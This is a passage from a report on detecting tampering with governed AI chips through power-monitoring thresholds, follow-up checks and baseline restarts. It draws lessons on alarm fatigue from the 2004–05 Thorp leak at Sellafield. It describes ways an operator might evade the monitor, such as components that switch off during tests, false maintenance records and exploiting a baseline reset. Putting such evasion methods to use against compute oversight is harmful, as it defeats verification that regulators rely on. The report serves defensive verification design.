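Related methods have the same gap. Ansari cites classifiers that used signals such as power and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But no one has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their workloads. On-chip metering does not even have a working prototype yet.

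A sensible policy would test any monitor before making it compulsory. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends this for location checks. Companies would first choose their own methods, and after a testing period the Bureau of Industry and Security could require the ones that worked best.

### From a warning to an inspection

A verifier can set a lower threshold for a warning, which triggers cheap remote checks, and a higher one for an alarm, which can lead to an inspection. For the 100,000-chip fleet, a warning level of 84 would produce about 17 false warnings a week, and an alarm level of 152 would produce one false alarm a year. A one-watt component would trigger the warning after an average of 63 days and the alarm after 119. Only about one in 900 clean chips that reached the warning level would go on to reach the alarm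 level, compared with nearly all tampered chips.

The verifier can use the time between the two levels to look for an explanation.

| Check | What it may reveal | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attestation | Altered firmware or settings | A component soldered on beside the chip |
| Neighbouring chips | A hot room, a driver update, a shared power fault | Identical tampering across the site |
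| Maintenance records | A repair, a replacement part, a moved server | False records, tampering during a real repair |
| Standard workload | A change that remains when the job is the same | A component that switches off during tests |
| Physical inspection | Broken seals, added parts | Changes inside the chip's package |

The fresh attestation takes little time and should come first. Comparing neighbouring chips and reading the maintenance records are also quick, but any explanation they suggest needs to fit the size and timing of the change. If a driver update raised a chip's power reading by one watt, other chips of that model with the same update should show about the same rise.

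The standard workload can settle many of the remaining cases. Suppose each hour-long test measures average power repeatably to within 2 watts, so that a one-watt component causes a shift of 0.5 standard deviations. An SPRT with a false-alarm probability of 0.001 and a missed-detection probability of 0.01 would need on average 54 tests to identify a tampered chip and 37 to clear an untampered one. That is about two days of testing, whereas waiting for the monitor to reach its alarm level would take another 56 days. Running the tests back to back would make their errors less independent, so the verifier should spread them over a longer period.

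These tests should count only new readings. The old ones triggered the warning because they were unusually high, so checking them again adds no evidence. The verifier should also compare the results with the same workload's results at enrolment or with readings from a trusted external meter. If a bad baseline caused the warning, testing against that baseline would repeat the error.

Physical inspection is expensive and should be the last step for a single chip, although a failed attestation or a refusal to run the tests could justify going straight to it. CSET recommends using inspections to follow up leads from remote location checks. An alarm that survived all the remote checks would be a much better basis for a report under the Chip Security Act than a total that had just crossed a threshold.

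### Restarting the total

After an alarm, the verifier has to decide what value to restart the total from. If an inspector finds a harmless cause, such as a worn fan, the verifier can measure its effect with the standard workload, correct the baseline and restart from zero.

If nobody finds a cause for an alarm and the monitor restarts from zero, a tampered chip would run for an average of 119 days before the next alarm. Restarting from half the threshold would cut this to 64 days, and on a clean chip it would add only about a one-in-2,000 chance of a false alarm. The verifier should keep a record of the first alarm. A clean chip would run for an average of 100,000 years before a false alarm, so two alarms from the same chip are almost certainly not due to chance. Either the baseline is wrong or something has changed.

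During an investigation, it is better to save the old total as evidence and start a new one alongside it than to leave the total above the threshold. A monitor that is already in alarm can't signal a further change.

An attacker could also exploit the restart. For example, they might partly block a fan, wait for the alarm, show the verifier the blocked fan, and add a component while the baseline is being corrected. The verifier should therefore check the hardware before accepting a new baseline, even when the alarm has a harmless explanation.

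### How many alarms are real

When tampering is rare, most alarms may be false even if the monitor is good. Suppose attackers alter 10 of the 100,000 chips in a year and the monitor catches nine of them. If it also gives 880 false alarms, only 9 of its 889 alarms are real, or about 1%. If the higher threshold cuts false alarms to one a year and the monitor still catches nine altered chips, 90% of its alarms are real.

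But the second figure leaves out harmless changes. If one chip in 1,000 develops a fault each year that permanently raises its power draw, the monitor will raise another 100 alarms, and the share of real ones will fall to 9 in 110, or 8%. Raising the threshold further would barely help, because these chips really have changed, and only the follow-up checks can distinguish them from the tampered ones. If the checks cleared 95% of the harmless cases and kept eight of the nine real ones, about 60% of the remaining cases would be real.

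If only 1% of alarms are caused by tampering, an inspector who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99% of the time. Inspectors soon learn to expect a harmless explanation, and may keep expecting one even when the evidence of tampering becomes strong.

### The leak at Thorp

Staff at the Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield weighed and sampled dissolved fuel in two suspended tanks to measure its uranium and plutonium. Accountants compared the result with the amount expected from reactor records. In 2004 the swaying of one tank cracked its feed pipe, and dissolved fuel began to leak onto the floor of a sealed cell before anyone had measured it.

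An investigation by the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found that the leak began before 28 August 2004. Staff discovered it on 20 April 2005. By then 83 cubic metres of liquid had escaped, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*, which summarises the investigation. The liquid contained about 22 tonnes of nuclear fuel, including around 160 kilograms of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities. It all stayed inside the cell, and the HSE found no evidence of harm to workers or the public.

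The plant had plenty of evidence of the leak. The table combines the HSE's findings with those of the operator's board of inquiry, as reported by Nuclear Engineering International. The accountancy figures are the percentage difference between expected and measured material, which normally stayed within 0.45% either way. A *sump* is a low point in the cell floor where leaked liquid collects.

| Date | Evidence | What staff did |
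|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | Accountancy difference of 0.59% | Treated it as insignificant |
| 28 August 2004 | 50 grams of uranium per litre in a sump sample | Faxed the result because a computer link was down, but did not enter it |
| 26 November 2004 | 9 grams per litre in a second sump | Nothing |
| 15 January 2005 | Sump level jumped 8 cm, cell temperature rose 3 °C | Nothing |
| 24 February 2005 | About 60 grams per litre in the second sump | Nothing |
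| 17 March 2005 | Accountancy difference of 3% | Blamed a calculation error and kept the plant running |
| 13–14 April 2005 | Accountancy differences of 3.9% and 9% | Requested a camera inspection on 15 April |

By March, a better statistical test would have made little difference. The 3% figure was nearly seven times the normal limit, and an independent check had confirmed it, but staff still thought the complexity of the calculation had produced an error. At a meeting on 22 March, preliminary figures for the next batch of fuel reassured them by showing no significant loss, but the final figure was 9%.

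An accountancy difference of 0.59% meant little by itself, but the sump should have contained no uranium. Combined in August, the two results would have pointed strongly to a leak, about eight months before anyone discovered it. The leak seems to have been small until the pipe broke completely in January, so a prompt response could have prevented much of the loss. But different teams handled the accounts and the sumps, and the plant's operational managers did not know about the accountants' growing concern until April.

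Staff were slow to suspect a leak because they didn't believe one could happen. According to the US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005), they reasoned that Thorp was a new plant, built to the highest standards, and that the sump alarm would go off if it ever did leak. They therefore treated the silence of the high-level alarm as evidence that there was no leak.

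The gauge behind that alarm did not work. Livens and Bodel report in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* that it had been showing a "low" alarm 85% of the time since 2000. It gave more than 100 such warnings between July 2004 and March 2005, and staff investigated two. Supervisors cared about high readings, which would indicate a leak, and had come to regard low ones as normal. When the camera found the liquid, the gauge was still showing a normal level. After a reset, its reading jumped from 0.2 to 1.8 metres.

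The control room made old alarms easy to forget. Human Factors 101's *THORP (Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant)* explains that each new alarm pushed older ones down the screen, and that operators also saw alarms from parts of the plant they didn't run. Nobody kept a formal log of alarms that stayed on. *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, 2006), a paper from the operator's own group of companies, says that operators missed the uranium samples chiefly because they had so much information to deal with.

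The request of 15 April was for a camera inspection inside the cell over the weekend of 16–17 April, with priority over production. Operations managers, who did not know the reason for the inspection, thought it was too much work for the shift team and postponed it.

Thorp had also had a warning from a smaller leak in 1998. An internal investigation of that leak made 28 recommendations, mostly about the sumps and their gauges, but the company kept no formal record of how far it had carried them out. The operator pleaded guilty to breaching its site licence, and a court fined it £500,000 in October 2006. The plant did not get permission to restart until January 2007.

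Good statistics are of little use if people have learned to explain the alarms away. Thorp's staff had every reason to want to find the leak, but the operator of a governed chip may want tampering to go unnoticed, and will usually be the one explaining the alarm. The verifier should make someone independent of the operator responsible for each alarm, with a deadline and the authority to order an inspection. It should also decide beforehand what would disprove each harmless explanation. At Thorp, staff should have ruled out "calculation error" once an independent check confirmed the figure.

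The verifier can test this part of the system too by occasionally planting a change in the live data without telling the people who answer the alarms. If the total crosses the threshold and nobody orders the next check by the deadline, the monitor fails the test.
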